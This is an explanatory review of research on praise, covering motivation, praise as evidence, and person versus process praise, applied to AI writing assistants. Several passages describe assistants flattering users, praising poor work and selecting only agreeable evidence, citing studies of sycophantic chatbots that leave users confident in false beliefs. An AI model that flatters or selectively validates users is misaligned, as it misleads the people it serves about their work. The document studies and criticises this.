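The seven studies of children are too few to establish whether praise helps or harms them. The confidence interval runs from −0.11 to 0.34, which is compatible with slight harm, no effect, or a benefit as large as the average across all ages. The studies do show that children's free-choice behaviour benefited less than students' did, though reported interest did not differ by age. Deci and colleagues suggest possible reasons, which they did not test. Adults often use rewards to manage children's behaviour,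 so children may hear praise as another attempt to do so. Students may also be better at separating the information in a compliment from what the speaker wants.

A 2008 experiment with toddlers, which Ryan and colleagues describe, gives some reason to think praise is at least safer than prizes. Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello gave children of about 20 months chances to help an adult who had dropped something. When a child helped, the adult did nothing, offered thanks and mild praise, or gave the child a cube that worked a jingling toy. The children who had earned cubes were later less likely to help than those in the other two groups.

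### Praise that puts pressure on people

Cognitive evaluation theory implies that some praise should reduce interest, and a few experiments have tested this by varying the wording of the praise. In one, Ryan gave some students their scores and said they were well above average, and told others, "Excellent, you should keep up the good work." In another, Thane Pittman and colleagues told some participants that they were doing really well compared with most people, and told others that most of the data so far had been unusable but that theirs would be useful if they kept it up. *Relation of reward contingency and interpersonal context*, a 1983 experiment by Ryan, Mims and Koestner with 96 students, added pressure to its praise with the words "just as you should".

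Deci and colleagues found four studies that compared informational praise with controlling praise. In the three that also had a group with no feedback, informational praise raised interest relative to that group (effect size 0.66), and controlling praise reduced it (effect size −0.44). So adding a few words of pressure may be enough to make praise reduce interest instead of raising it.

Cameron and Pierce were not persuaded. They had left this distinction out of their own meta-analysis because they knew of only one or two relevant studies, most of them without a proper comparison group, and they cite a 1995 meta-analysis that found no significant effect of either kind of praise. They are right that there are few studies. Three can't establish the size of an effect, and the confidence interval for controlling praise runs from −0.82 (large) to −0.07 (negligible). But in all three, the effect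 was in the direction the theory predicts.

Some people may also feel pressured by praise more readily than others. In one of Deci's 1972 experiments, praise raised men's interest but not women's, and Deci and colleagues cite three later studies in which women tended to experience praise as more controlling than men did. These studies are small and decades old, so it would be unwise to design an assistant around them, but they suggest that praise can increase interest on average while doing nothing for some people.

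### How an assistant's praise differs

None of these experiments involved an AI assistant, so their results may not apply to one. The main reason for doubt is that assistants praise people so often that regular users must come to expect it. Deci and colleagues think praise helps partly because it is usually unexpected. They predict that praise would weaken interest if people took up an activity specifically to get it, but knew of no research that tested this.

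For the prediction to apply, a person must do more than expect praise. Someone who has written stories for years, and knows that the assistant will say something nice about the next one, may not be writing for the assistant. The danger is greater for someone who starts a story in order to paste it in and hear how good it is. Hewett and Conway describe the same process in terms of salience, or how much a reward stands out. People tend to see a salient reward as their reason for acting, and a compliment in the first line of every reply is hard to miss.

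In the three most relevant studies, people learned beforehand that someone would evaluate them, and then received positive feedback. Their free-choice interest was lower by 0.40. A user who asks an assistant "What do you think?" also expects a judgment, but has requested it, whereas the experimenters imposed theirs. According to cognitive evaluation theory, that difference should matter a great deal. People awaiting an evaluation may also worry that it will be bad, which users have little reason to do if the assistant praises everything.

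An assistant's praise also depends too little on quality. Cameron and Pierce, who are more optimistic about rewards, accept that they do harm when they are tangible, promised and unrelated to performance. An assistant's compliment is not tangible, but users can more or less count on it, even for middling work. Whether that makes it harmful depends partly on what users think they have to do to get it. In Deci and colleagues' analysis, rewards for working on a task reduced free-choice behaviour by 0.40, while rewards that did not depend on the task at all, such as payment for turning up, had no significant effect. If a user gets compliments for a story, a shopping list and a question about trains, the compliments may seem unrelated to writing, in which case they would do little harm and presumably little good.

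Constant superlatives might also spoil more moderate praise. The largest loss of interest in the meta-analysis, 0.88, occurred in six studies where people could receive less than the maximum reward. In one, participants who had hoped for up to two dollars got one, and so learned that they had fallen short. If an assistant calls most stories stunning, a writer who hears only that "the kettle scene works" may likewise conclude that their story fell short. Applying six studies of tangible rewards to praise is a big stretch, but they give some reason for an assistant to avoid extravagant praise, so that its modest praise still means something.

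A company might use praise to keep people talking. According to cognitive evaluation theory, this would weaken users' interest only if they sensed it, because the harm comes from feeling controlled. Users who wrongly suspect this motive might also lose some interest in writing. Manipulation that nobody notices may still be wrong, but for reasons other than lost interest. Wording is a more practical concern, because an assistant can easily write "You're on a roll, you should write the next scene now," which is close to the sentences that reduced interest in the experiments.

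To test this directly, researchers could recruit people who already write stories for pleasure and give them an assistant for two months. Everyone would receive the same kind of advice. One group would get no praise. The other groups would get equal numbers of compliments on particular passages, either at the start of every session or at unpredictable times, with or without a nudge to keep going. The researchers would then take the assistant away for a month and record how much people wrote when nobody was going to read it. If expected praise is the problem, writers who got it every session should write less than those who got it unpredictably or not at all. If pressure is the problem, praised writers who were nudged should write less than those who weren't. The researchers would need about 145 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.33 standard deviations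 between two groups.

### Praise addiction

Some people fear that users will come to need praise, which is a stronger claim than that they will lose interest in their work. In 2001 the psychologists Roy Baumeister and Kathleen Vohs proposed something similar about narcissists, whom they described as addicted to esteem. They suggested that narcissists crave admiration, want more of it as they get used to it, and suffer when it stops. Their theoretical article drew an analogy with drugs. It focused on narcissists rather than people in general, and it did not report an experiment in which people heard regular praise and then lost it.

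The experiments on interest offer a little evidence that people don't quickly come to depend on praise. Researchers usually measured interest after the praise had ended, so people who had come to need it should have lost interest in the task. On average, they spent more time on it than people who had heard no praise. In Deci's puzzle experiment, the students heard praise only in the second session and kept their interest in the third. But dependence is unlikely to form in one session, so we can't infer from these results what months of compliments would do.

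Some users' reports that they love an assistant's praise are weak evidence that they depend on it, because people can love things they could easily do without. Better evidence would be that the same compliment pleased users less after some weeks, or that they felt worse when the praise stopped than people who had never had it. Researchers could also let users choose between a flattering assistant and a plain one that gives better advice, and see whether those who had heard the most praise were the most willing to give up the better advice. An AI company could run much of this study by reducing praise for a random sample of its users and following them for a few months.

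## Praise as information: what people can infer from it

A compliment is evidence about the work, and how strong that evidence is depends largely on how often the speaker praises bad work. Praise from someone who praises everything may be pleasant to hear, but a writer can learn almost nothing from it.

### What a compliment is worth

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, makes this exact. Applied to an essay that is either good or poor, it is

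P(good | praise) = P(praise | good) · P(good) / [P(praise | good) · P(good) + P(praise | poor) · P(poor)],

where the bar means "given". Suppose a student thinks an essay is as likely to be good as poor, so P(good) is 0.5. An editor praises 80% of good essays and 20% of poor ones. If the editor praises this one, the probability that it is good rises to 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.1), or 0.80.

Now suppose the student shows the essay to an assistant that praises 95% of good essays and 85% of poor ones. If the assistant praises the essay, the probability that it is good rises only to 0.475 / (0.475 + 0.425), or about 0.53. If the assistant doesn't praise it, the probability falls to 0.025 / (0.025 + 0.075), or 0.25.

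| Reader | Praises good essays | Praises poor essays | Chance the essay is good after praise | Chance after no praise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective editor | 80% | 20% | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Generous assistant | 95% | 85% | 0.53 | 0.25 |
| The same assistant with half its compliments removed at random | 47.5% | 42.5% | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| Assistant that never praises | 0% | 0% | – | 0.50 |

The rates are invented, but real models' praise also varies little with quality. The generous assistant's silence is informative, but it withholds praise from only one essay in ten. A student who took praise to mean "good" and silence to mean "poor" would be right 80% of the time with the editor and 55% with the assistant. It would take 12 or 13 independent compliments from the assistant to provide as much evidence as one from the editor. Asking the same model again doesn't produce independent compliments,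 because it will tend to make the same mistake each time.

If users know that an assistant never praises, they can infer nothing from a lack of praise. Someone used to the generous assistant would take the same lack of praise as bad news and lower their estimate to 0.25. So a company that suddenly removed praise without telling users would discourage all of them, including those with good essays. Users could still learn from the criticism. If an assistant finds one small problem in one essay and nine serious ones in another, most people can tell which is better.

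As the table shows, removing half of an assistant's compliments at random leaves each remaining compliment exactly as informative as before. Praise becomes more informative only if the assistant cuts it mainly from poor work, which requires telling poor work from good. The models that Rashkin and colleagues tested on damaged stories were bad at this, though newer ones may be better.

Leaving praise to people makes it more informative only if those people are selective. If a sister praises 95% of good stories and 85% of poor ones, her praise is no more informative than that of an assistant that praises at the same rates, though it may be valuable in other ways.

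The calculation treats praise as a yes or no and leaves out its content. Praise such as "The kettle scene works, because neither brother mentions their mother" is useful even from a speaker with a poor record, because it gives a reason that the writer can check against the page.

### Whether people discount generous praise

Even four-year-olds give more weight to praise from someone who gives it selectively. In *Young children use statistical evidence to infer the informativeness of praise*, Asaba, Hembacher and colleagues (2018) showed two videos to 40 children aged four and five. In each, a teacher looked at a pupil's six tracings of shapes, three that followed the lines well and three that plainly didn't. One teacher said "Wow, that's great!" about all six. The other said it only about the good ones and called the rest okay, in an equally positive tone.

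The children had each made two tracings, which were now hidden in envelopes. They heard that each teacher had looked at a different tracing and called it great, and then they chose the one they thought was better. They chose the tracing praised by the selective teacher 72.5% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

The selective teacher had also praised less often, so the researchers tested whether the children simply valued rare praise. They showed 23 four-year-olds the selective teacher and one who praised the three bad tracings and called the good ones okay. Both teachers praised equally often, and 74% of the children still sided with the one whose praise had matched the work.

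Adults followed the selective teacher more reliably than children did, with 87% of 86 adults doing so when they judged another child's hidden tracings. Of these adults, 93% said the teacher who praised everything was the one trying to be nice, while the children had no consistent view. Children may notice whether praise fits the work without working out why a teacher would exaggerate. That would fit older research reviewed by Henderlong and Lepper, in which children up to about third grade tended to take insincere remarks at face value.

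These experiments show which of two sources people trust more, but not that people ignore the generous one. They also made the comparison easy, because everyone could see the tracings the teachers were judging. A user mostly sees an assistant's praise for the user's own work, and may be asking because they can't judge it. Users could quickly test an assistant by pasting in something they know is bad, but probably few do. The adults were also judging a stranger's tracings rather than their own, and Henderlong and Lepper cite research from the 1960s suggesting that adults have trouble detecting insincere flattery about themselves.

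### When praise suggests low ability

Praise can also lower people's opinion of themselves if they already know how well they did. If praise depends partly on what the speaker expected, as in Vennemeyer and colleagues' formula, they can infer that expectation from the praise. An engineer who hears "Brilliant!" for a correct sum may conclude that the speaker expected very little.

Henderlong and Lepper describe a 1986 experiment by the psychologist Wulf-Uwe Meyer and colleagues. Two adults took an ability test so that two "teachers", who were working for the experimenters, would know roughly how able each was. Both adults then solved a related task correctly. One heard warm praise from both teachers, and the other heard only that the solution was right. Typically, the praised adults concluded that they had done badly on the earlier test and felt worse, while the others concluded that they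 had done well.

Young children don't take praise as a sign of lower ability. In a 1979 study by Meyer and colleagues, adults and high-school students thought a pupil who got no praise was more able than one who was praised for the same result, while fifth-graders in a remedial class thought the opposite. In 1987, Barker and Graham showed videos of similar scenes to children aged 4 to 12. The younger children thought the praised pupil was more able, while the older ones thought the unpraised pupil was. A later comparison of age groups found no sign of this inference in children under nine.

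The usual explanation is that young children think effort and ability go together. From about third grade, they begin to understand that if two people get the same result, the one who tried harder is probably less able. *Conceptions of ability and the interpretation of praise, blame, and material rewards* tested this with 79 pupils in fourth, sixth and eighth grade. Pupils who understood this trade-off between effort and ability rated a praised child as less able than another child with the same score. But many pupils reasoned more simply, as the engineer did, that the praised child must usually do worse, an inference that doesn't depend on any beliefs about effort.

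Praise for mediocre work can also suggest a low opinion of someone's ability. *How Praise Can Motivate—or Stifle*, an article from the American teachers' union AFT, points out that people criticise others for not trying but seldom for lacking ability. An older pupil who is told that half-finished work is fine may therefore conclude that the teacher thinks they can't do better.

How often people draw such conclusions is unclear. *The Paradoxical Effect of Praise and Blame* (Kaspar and Stelz, 2013) cites several studies in which an average of 64% of participants did so, though the share varied widely between studies. In the paper's own study, 141 people aged 11 to 96 read about two pupils who did equally well on an easy test and equally badly on a hard one. The teacher praised one pupil for passing and blamed the other for failing. About 43% of participants thought the teacher considered the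 praised pupil less able, and about 47% thought the teacher considered that pupil more able. The scenario combines praise with blame, so it doesn't isolate the effect of praise.

People who explained the teacher's behaviour by the pupils' ability mostly thought the teacher rated the praised pupil lower (15 against 4). Those who explained it by how much the teacher liked each pupil mostly thought the teacher rated the praised pupil higher (32 against 17). A user who thinks an assistant is merely being friendly is therefore unlikely to feel insulted by its praise.

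Henderlong and Lepper doubt that these studies resemble ordinary life, where two pupils seldom do identical work side by side and get different responses. A 1981 study that followed pupils over twelve lessons is closer to ordinary classrooms. Pupils whose teachers did not praise their answers to memory questions came to think better of their memories, unlike pupils who were praised for the same answers. Their opinions of their creativity did not change.

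With a general-purpose assistant, the risk is probably small. Users can't compare themselves with a peer who wasn't praised, and according to Kaspar and Stelz, the effect requires a speaker who knows how able the person is. An assistant that tutors a pupil for a year and remembers their mistakes comes much closer to meeting that condition.

People other than the recipient may also draw conclusions from praise. *You did incredibly well!* reports that teachers' inflated praise can make children from poorer backgrounds seem less smart, though more hardworking. This is a drawback of adjusting praise to expectations of the user, separate from any harm that inflated praise does to children with low self-esteem. If an assistant praises one pupil more than another for the same answer, anyone who compares the replies can see which pupil it expected less from.

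### Working out why someone offers a reward

The economists Bénabou and Tirole (2003), in *Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivation*, give a more general account of how a reward can reveal bad news. They model a person deciding whether to attempt something and someone better informed, such as a parent, who wants them to try. When the parent offers a reward, the person asks what the parent must know to have offered it.

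Suppose that passing an exam is worth 10 to a child, but revising takes enough effort that the child will do it only for an expected gain of at least 6. A child with an 80% chance of passing expects to gain 8 and will revise without encouragement. A child with a 40% chance expects only 4 and won't. If the parent promises a reward worth a further 5 for passing, the weaker child can expect 0.4 × (10 + 5) = 6, which is just enough.

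Now suppose the child doesn't know which of these describes them, but the parent has seen the school report. The parent has no reason to pay a child who would revise anyway, so an offer proves that the report was bad. The child revises this time but, having learned that their chances are poor, needs to be paid again before the next exam. In the model, a parent who has seen a bad report sometimes offers nothing and hopes the child will assume it was good, so the lack of an offer is only mildly encouraging.

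This gives another explanation of why promised money can reduce people's later interest, alongside overjustification and the feeling of being controlled. It doesn't carry over directly to praise, because most compliments come after the task. Bénabou and Tirole distinguish rewards promised beforehand from those that someone chooses to give afterwards, which can be good news. Someone who gets an unexpected bonus may learn that the task was hard, and so that they are talented, or that the boss values the result.

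A reward is bad news only if the person giving it also knows something the recipient doesn't, and is more inclined to give it when the recipient is weak or the task is unattractive. An assistant partly meets the first condition. It has processed far more stories than most writers have read, but it knows little about the user's other work or how long the draft took. It barely meets the second, because models adjust their praise only a little to a user's ability.

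The model also assumes that the person offering the reward benefits from the other's effort. An assistant has no obvious interest in whether anyone writes a second story, though the company behind it may want the writer to come back. A user who thinks this through should conclude that they can infer little about themselves from the praise, which is disappointing but isn't evidence of low ability.

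Bénabou and Tirole's remarks on credibility apply more directly to assistants. A teacher with one pupil would always like to call that pupil talented, so the pupil has no reason to believe it. A teacher with a whole class can be believed, because everyone knows roughly what share of pupils are talented, and a teacher who praises more than that share loses credibility with all of them. The teacher therefore does best to save compliments for pupils who deserve them. An assistant talks to its users one at a time, and none of them can count the compliments it gives to others. Published measurements of how often each model praises poor work could give users some of this missing information.

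### Taking a biased source at face value

People can discount praise correctly only if they know roughly how generous the source is. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) models what happens when they don't know this about chatbots that select agreeable evidence. Compliments can mislead people in the same way.

In the model, a person has seen some data, d₀, and settles on a hypothesis, h\*. They choose it at random, with likelier hypotheses having a better chance, and tell a chatbot about it. An unbiased chatbot ignores h\* and supplies examples from the true process, so the person gradually gets closer to the truth. A sycophantic chatbot supplies examples of what one would see if h\* were true. The person takes each new example, d₁, for independent evidence and updates by Bayes' rule:

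p(h | d₀, d₁) ∝ p(d₁ | h) · p(h | d₀).

Examples generated from the person's guess, h\*, tend to fit it, so the person grows more confident in it. But the chatbot would have supplied equally good support for any other guess, so the examples contain no new information about which guess is right. Batista and Griffiths prove that, averaged over everyone who might have the conversation, the probability people assign to each hypothesis does not change. Suppose 90 of 100 people begin with a wrong guess. After a long conversation, nearly all 100 are nearly certain, and about 90 are still wrong.

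The same thing can happen with praise. Suppose the student wrongly believes that the generous assistant is as selective as the editor. One compliment raises the student's confidence that the essay is good to 0.80, and three that seem independent raise it to about 0.98. The assistant praises 85% of poor essays, so a student with a poor essay will usually become just as confident.

To test the model, Batista and Griffiths had 557 people play a version of a 1960 puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason. The players tried to find the rule behind a set of three numbers, beginning with 2-4-6. The rule was that all three numbers were even, but people tend to guess something narrower, such as "goes up by two". Over three rounds, they stated their guess, rated its likelihood from 0 to 100 and got a new set of numbers from GPT-5.1. The groups differed in how the model chose the numbers:

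| New numbers | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted the player's guess (8-10-12 for "goes up by two") | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Chosen by the model without special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |
| Broke the player's guess (2-8-14) | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |

Players who saw random even numbers found the rule five times as often as those who used the unmodified model. The difference between showing numbers that fitted a guess and showing numbers that contradicted it was small enough to be chance. Contradicting numbers may have helped little because 2-8-14 rules out "goes up by two" but leaves "goes up in equal steps", while random numbers rule out many wrong guesses at once. Most players who saw random numbers still didn't find the rule, but they learned that they were wrong. More of them left before giving a final rating (16%, against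 2% of those whose guesses were always confirmed), so their average loss of confidence is less certain.

In a fifth group, the one most relevant to praise, the model had instructions to validate players' thinking enthusiastically and make them feel intelligent, but no instructions about the numbers. These players found the rule 11.8% of the time, slightly more often than players who used the ordinary model. The difference means little because none of the planned pairwise comparisons included this group. Still, this experiment gives no sign that warmth made people worse at finding the rule, and the choice of examples probably mattered more. Agreeable chatbots may nonetheless inflate people's opinions of their own intelligence.

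The puzzle was abstract, took about five minutes, had nothing at stake and had a right answer. Batista and Griffiths acknowledge that in creative work, it is often correct to go along with what the user has in mind. For example, the writer of the kettle story may want help keeping it quiet and domestic, and evidence that readers prefer thrillers would be of no use.

Still, an assistant can mislead a writer with compliments that are all true. The kettle scene does work. But if the assistant also praises the title and the younger brother's silences, and doesn't mention the slow opening or the last paragraph, it has selected only the evidence that the story is good. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) describes simulated conversations between a sycophantic chatbot and a perfectly rational user. The user could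 still become dangerously confident in a false belief when the chatbot was unable to make false claims, and also when the user knew that it might be sycophantic.

People can know that a source might be biased without knowing how biased it is. Suppose the student thinks the assistant is equally likely to be as selective as the editor or as generous as it really is. One compliment then raises the student's estimate to 0.625, when it should raise it only to 0.53. A general warning that assistants can be flattering would leave many users in this position. An assistant that mentions a story's main faults along with its merits gives the writer better information than a guess about how much to discount its praise.

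## What is praised: the person, the process or the product

Praise can also suggest why someone succeeded. "You have a rare gift for dialogue" attributes the kettle scene to talent, while "You built up that quarrel patiently" attributes it to patience. Both are pleasant to read, and the difference may not matter until something goes wrong. If a magazine rejects the story, a writer who accepted the first explanation may start to doubt their talent, while one who accepted the second can try again.

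In most experiments with children, those praised for their ability tended to cope worse after a failure than those praised for their effort or methods. There is less evidence about adults, and the effects are probably smaller than the famous early experiments suggest. There is also stronger evidence that praising the person can do harm than that praising the process does good.

### Praise, then failure

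*Praise for Intelligence Can Undermine Children's Motivation and Performance* (Mueller and Dweck, 1998) reports six experiments with American fifth-graders. In the first, 128 children each spent four minutes on ten puzzles from Raven's Progressive Matrices, an intelligence test in which people work out the missing piece of a pattern. The experimenter told every child that they had done very well and had "a really high score". She added "You must be smart at these problems" for some children, "You must have worked hard at these problems" for others, and nothing for the rest.

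She then asked the children what kind of problems they would like to do if there was time at the end. Three options were ways of looking good, such as problems that were "pretty easy, so I'll do well". The fourth was problems they would learn a lot from, even if they wouldn't look so smart. Next, everyone attempted puzzles meant for seventh-graders. They solved fewer than two out of ten on average, and the experimenter told them they had done a lot worse. Finally, the children rated the puzzles, explained their failure and tried a third set, which was as easy as the first.

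| | Praise for intelligence | Praise for the score only | Praise for effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose problems that would make them look good | 67% | About half | 8% |
| Wanted to take the puzzles home (1 to 6) | 3.25 | 4.30 | 4.53 |
| Enjoyed the puzzles (1 to 6) | 4.11 | 4.52 | 4.89 |
| Change in problems solved, first set to third | −0.92 | +0.13 | +1.21 |

Children who were told they were smart solved about one problem fewer on the third set than on the first, despite the practice, while those who were told they had worked hard solved about one more. The gap between the two groups is about 1.35 standard deviations, which is very large for a few words of praise.

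The children in Mueller and Dweck's control group were praised for their score, so the experiment compares praise for intelligence and for effort with praise for a result, which is closer to what assistants usually give. Children praised only for their score did better afterwards than those praised for intelligence and somewhat worse than those praised for effort. The experiment can't show how praise for intelligence or effort compares with no praise.

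The other five experiments were smaller, with 46 to 88 children each, and tested possible explanations. In two, none of the children failed, and praise for intelligence did no visible harm to their enjoyment or their wish to continue. In another, the children wrote a description of the puzzles for a child they didn't know in another state and reported their own scores. Eleven of the 29 children praised for intelligence exaggerated their scores, compared with 4 of the 30 praised for effort and 4 of the 29 praised only for their score.

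In the experiment most relevant to assistants, one adult praised the children and then went out of sight, and a second adult, who knew nothing about the praise, told them they had done badly. The children praised for intelligence still enjoyed the puzzles less and blamed their ability more, so they were not simply afraid of disappointing the person who had praised them. A writer is in a similar position if an assistant praises their talent and an editor then rejects their story.

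The results were not perfectly consistent. In one of the four experiments that measured the children's choice of problems, praise made no reliable difference. The same was true in one of the four that measured their wish to continue after failing.

### If success means "I am clever"

Mueller and Dweck think that praise for intelligence teaches children to judge their intelligence by their results, so they take a low score to mean they are not clever. To test this, the researchers gave children a disk of 36 segments to divide among several possible reasons for their failure. In the first experiment, children praised for effort gave about 12 segments to not having worked hard enough, while children praised for intelligence gave about 5. A child who blames a lack of effort knows to work harder next time.

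Children praised for intelligence were more likely than those praised for effort to agree that people have a certain amount of intelligence and can't do much to change it. Dweck calls this belief a fixed mindset, and the belief that people can develop their abilities a growth mindset.

In *Person Versus Process Praise and Criticism*, Kamins and Dweck (1999) applied the same reasoning to children's sense of their own worth. A girl who hears "You're a good girl" after finishing a puzzle may conclude that she is good because she finished it, and that she would be less good if she hadn't. Psychologists call this contingent self-worth, a sense of one's value that depends on success or approval.

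The researchers had 64 kindergarten children act out scenes with dolls. In four scenes the child's doll did a job well, and the teacher doll praised the person ("You're a good girl"), the outcome ("That's the right way to do it") or the process ("You must have tried really hard"). After these scenes, the three groups felt equally good about themselves. In the last scene, the child's doll built a Lego house for the teacher, who pointed out that it had no windows.

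The children then said whether the scene made them feel good, nice, smart and capable at the task. On average, those in the person-praise group gave 2.2 positive answers out of four, compared with 3.0 after outcome praise and 3.3 after process praise. When the researchers asked what would happen next, one child in the person-praise group said, "I'd be punished." A child in the process-praise group said, "I'd take it apart and put in the windows."

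Some children in the person-praise group heard "I'm very proud of you", and they reacted much like those who heard "You're a good girl". So an assistant could give something close to person praise without mentioning talent or intelligence. But these were young children playing with dolls, only 12 of them heard outcome praise, and the study had no group without praise.

### Does person praise harm, or does process praise help?

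If children cope better after process praise than after person praise, the person praise may have harmed them, the process praise may have helped them, or both. Researchers can tell which only by including a group that receives no praise.

Henderlong Corpus and Lepper (2007), in *The Effects of Person Versus Performance Praise on Children's Motivation*, tested these kinds of praise on 93 fourth- and fifth-graders solving tangrams, puzzles in which seven small shapes fit together to make a larger one. As the children worked, an experimenter praised the person ("What a good puzzle-solver you are!"), the product ("That's the right solution again!") or the process ("You're using good puzzle-solving strategies!"), or just said a cheerful "OK". The children then tried much harder puzzles and received a poor score. Afterwards they ranked six gifts, including a tangram set, by preference, and did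 so again several weeks later.

The praise made no difference to the boys' rankings. The girls' average preference for the tangrams, on a scale where higher numbers mean a stronger preference, was:

| | Person praise | "OK" | Product praise | Process praise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same day | 3.58 | 4.63 | 5.17 | 5.08 |
| Weeks later | 3.50 | 3.71 | 5.17 | 4.83 |

On the first day, the girls who had heard person praise were noticeably less interested than the others, as if it had put them off. The only reliable differences, though, were between person praise and the two other kinds of praise. Weeks later, the girls who had heard only "OK" were nearly as uninterested as those who had heard person praise, which makes it look as if product and process praise had helped. There were only about 11 girls in each group, so this change could easily be chance.

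Product praise did at least as well as process praise in this study, which is reassuring for assistants. But praise had no reliable effect on how long children played with tangrams when left alone, or on how they explained their failure. The second result fits poorly with Mueller and Dweck's theory, which attributes much of praise's effect to how children explain failure.

Younger children responded differently. The same paper's other experiment tested 76 four- and five-year-olds. One to three weeks later, those who had received any of the three kinds of praise were more likely to play with the puzzles in their classroom than those who had been told "OK". The researchers suggest that children this young don't yet apply a lesson about success to a later failure. That is plausible, although the children in the doll experiment were only slightly older.

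In *Is no praise good praise?* (Skipper and Douglas, 2012), 145 British children aged 9 to 11 imagined three successes at school and then two failures. After each success, every child read their score, such as 5 out of 5. Some also read person praise ("You're really clever") and others process praise ("You worked really hard at this"). After the first failure, the children who had read person praise felt worse and rated their performance lower than those who had read only the scores. Children who had read process praise did not differ reliably from the score-only group. After the second failure, all three groups were equally discouraged.

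Skipper and Douglas conclude that a simple "10 out of 10" may be enough. However, every child had already read "You worked very hard on the problems" in the study's sample story, so praise for hard work may have added little. The study is better evidence that person praise can harm than that process praise is useless.

*On Feeding Those Hungry for Praise* (Brummelman, Thomaes and colleagues, 2014) provides the clearest comparison of praise with no praise. In the study, 313 Dutch children aged 8 to 13 played a computer game while a webmaster supposedly watched over the internet. After a practice round, each child got a message from the webmaster that said "Wow, you're great!" or "Wow, you did a great job!", or didn't mention the child's performance. The children then won or lost the next round.

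Among children who lost, shame rose from 0.51 to 0.77 on a scale from 0 to 4 after person praise. It did not rise reliably in the other two groups. The effect was strongest in children with low self-esteem, whom adults are also most inclined to praise this way. When the researchers asked 357 parents what they would say to various imaginary children, person praise made up 30% of their responses to children with low self-esteem and 14% of their responses to those with high self-esteem.

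### What holds for adults

*Effects of person versus process praise on student motivation* (Haimovitz and Henderlong Corpus, 2011) describes a study of 111 students at an American college. The students looked for the word "Nina" hidden in drawings by the cartoonist Al Hirschfeld and received written feedback, as an assistant's users do. After two successes, some read that they must have "a natural talent", some read that they must be using effective strategies, and some saw only their scores. The students then did badly on a third drawing.

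Students who read process praise reported more interest in the puzzles afterwards (5.65 out of 7) than those who read person praise (5.03). Students without praise came in between (5.28) and did not differ reliably from either group. Process praise made students feel more competent than no praise did. As with the tangrams, praise had no reliable effect on how students explained their performance. It also didn't affect how many asked for more puzzles or for their answers back.

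The effects on interest varied by year of study. Person praise lowered interest among second- and third-year students, process praise raised it among final-year students, and neither affected it among first-year students. The researchers had not predicted this pattern, and they combined the second- and third-year students after seeing that the two groups had responded alike, so the pattern is weak evidence.

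Skipper and Douglas repeated their experiment with 114 British university students, who imagined giving presentations and getting marks. After one failure, person praise again left the students feeling worse than marks alone did, and process praise made no reliable difference. Neither kind of praise affected whether they wanted to try again.

In an earlier experiment by Koestner, Zuckerman and Koestner (1987), college students praised for ability did better on puzzles and spent more time on them than students praised for effort or not praised at all. This seems to contradict the results above, but nobody in that experiment failed. Person praise may well help adults while they are succeeding and leave them slightly more vulnerable when they fail. The findings about exaggerated scores and shame come from children, and extending them to adults would be a guess.

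### Inflated praise

Praise that is too strong can also discourage some people, even when it is about their work. In *That's not Just Beautiful—That's Incredibly Beautiful!*, Brummelman, Thomaes and colleagues (2014) tested this with 240 children aged 8 to 12 at a science museum in the Netherlands. The children copied a Van Gogh painting and then received a note from a "professional painter" whom the researchers had invented. The note said "You made an incredibly beautiful drawing!" or "You made a beautiful drawing!", or gave no opinion of the drawing. The children then chose their next four pictures, each time picking between an easy one and a hard one from which they would learn more.

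On average, the notes made no difference to how many hard pictures the children chose. But compared with plain praise, inflated praise led children with low self-esteem to choose fewer, and children with high self-esteem to choose more. The researchers suggest that "incredibly beautiful" sets a standard that children with low self-esteem are afraid of not meeting. They ruled out two other explanations, because the children found the inflated note as sincere as the plain one and did not think it meant the painter had a low opinion of their ability.

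The harm appeared only in children whose self-esteem was more than 1.3 standard deviations below average, and the benefit in those more than half a standard deviation above it. If self-esteem follows a bell curve, about 10% of children would be better off without the "incredibly" and about 31% would be better off with it. The statistical evidence is only moderately strong, and the questionnaire measured self-esteem rather imprecisely. Still, designers of AI assistants can't assume that a user who sounds unsure needs bigger compliments.

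Adults often seem to make that assumption. In another part of the study, 712 adults, mostly parents, wrote what they would say to imaginary children. They gave inflated praise to 33% of those with low self-esteem and 18% of those with high self-esteem. If an assistant learns from examples of how people encourage each other, it could pick up the same habit.

### Mixed praise and praise at home

Outside experiments, people hear several kinds of praise from the same person. Henderlong Corpus and Good, in *The Effects of Praise on Children's Intrinsic Motivation Revisited*, describe a 2010 experiment in which Zentall and Morris gave kindergarten children different mixtures of person and process praise. Children were more motivated when more of the praise was about process, and they persisted less even when only a quarter of it was about the person. If that holds more widely, an occasional "you're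 a natural" could undo some of the benefit of process praise, though one experiment with five- and six-year-olds is weak evidence.

Gunderson and colleagues (2013), in *Parent Praise to 1- to 3-Year-Olds Predicts Children's Motivational Frameworks 5 Years Later*, filmed 53 families at home when the children were one to three. Children whose parents devoted a larger share of their praise to process were more likely, at seven or eight, to enjoy challenges and believe that people can improve their abilities. In a 2018 follow-up, the same researchers found that early process praise also predicted better school achievement in fourth grade, apparently through those beliefs.

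Such results are correlations, although Henderlong Corpus and Good call them "long-term consequences" of praise. Parents who comment on how their toddler stacked the blocks may also read more to the child, or their child may be unusually persistent and give them more to comment on. Researchers can adjust for some of these differences but can't rule them all out.

The studies of families also disagree about which kind of praise matters. Gunderson and colleagues found no link between early person praise and a fixed view of ability. Pomerantz and Kempner (2013) studied 120 older children, with an average age of ten. They found that mothers' person praise predicted a more fixed view of intelligence and less desire for challenge six months later, but process praise predicted neither. The children's ages could explain the difference, as could chance, since both samples were fairly small.

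### How far to trust the findings

Dweck has presented the results to teachers with great confidence. *The Perils and Promises of Praise*, an ASCD article for educators, says her studies consistently found that praise for intelligence gives students "a short burst of pride, followed by a long string of negative consequences". But each of the experiments on fifth-graders lasted one session, so they can't show a long string of consequences. Even *Mueller & Dweck (1998) Classic Study* (2020), a blog post that defends the original paper, accepts that some criticism of it has been justified.

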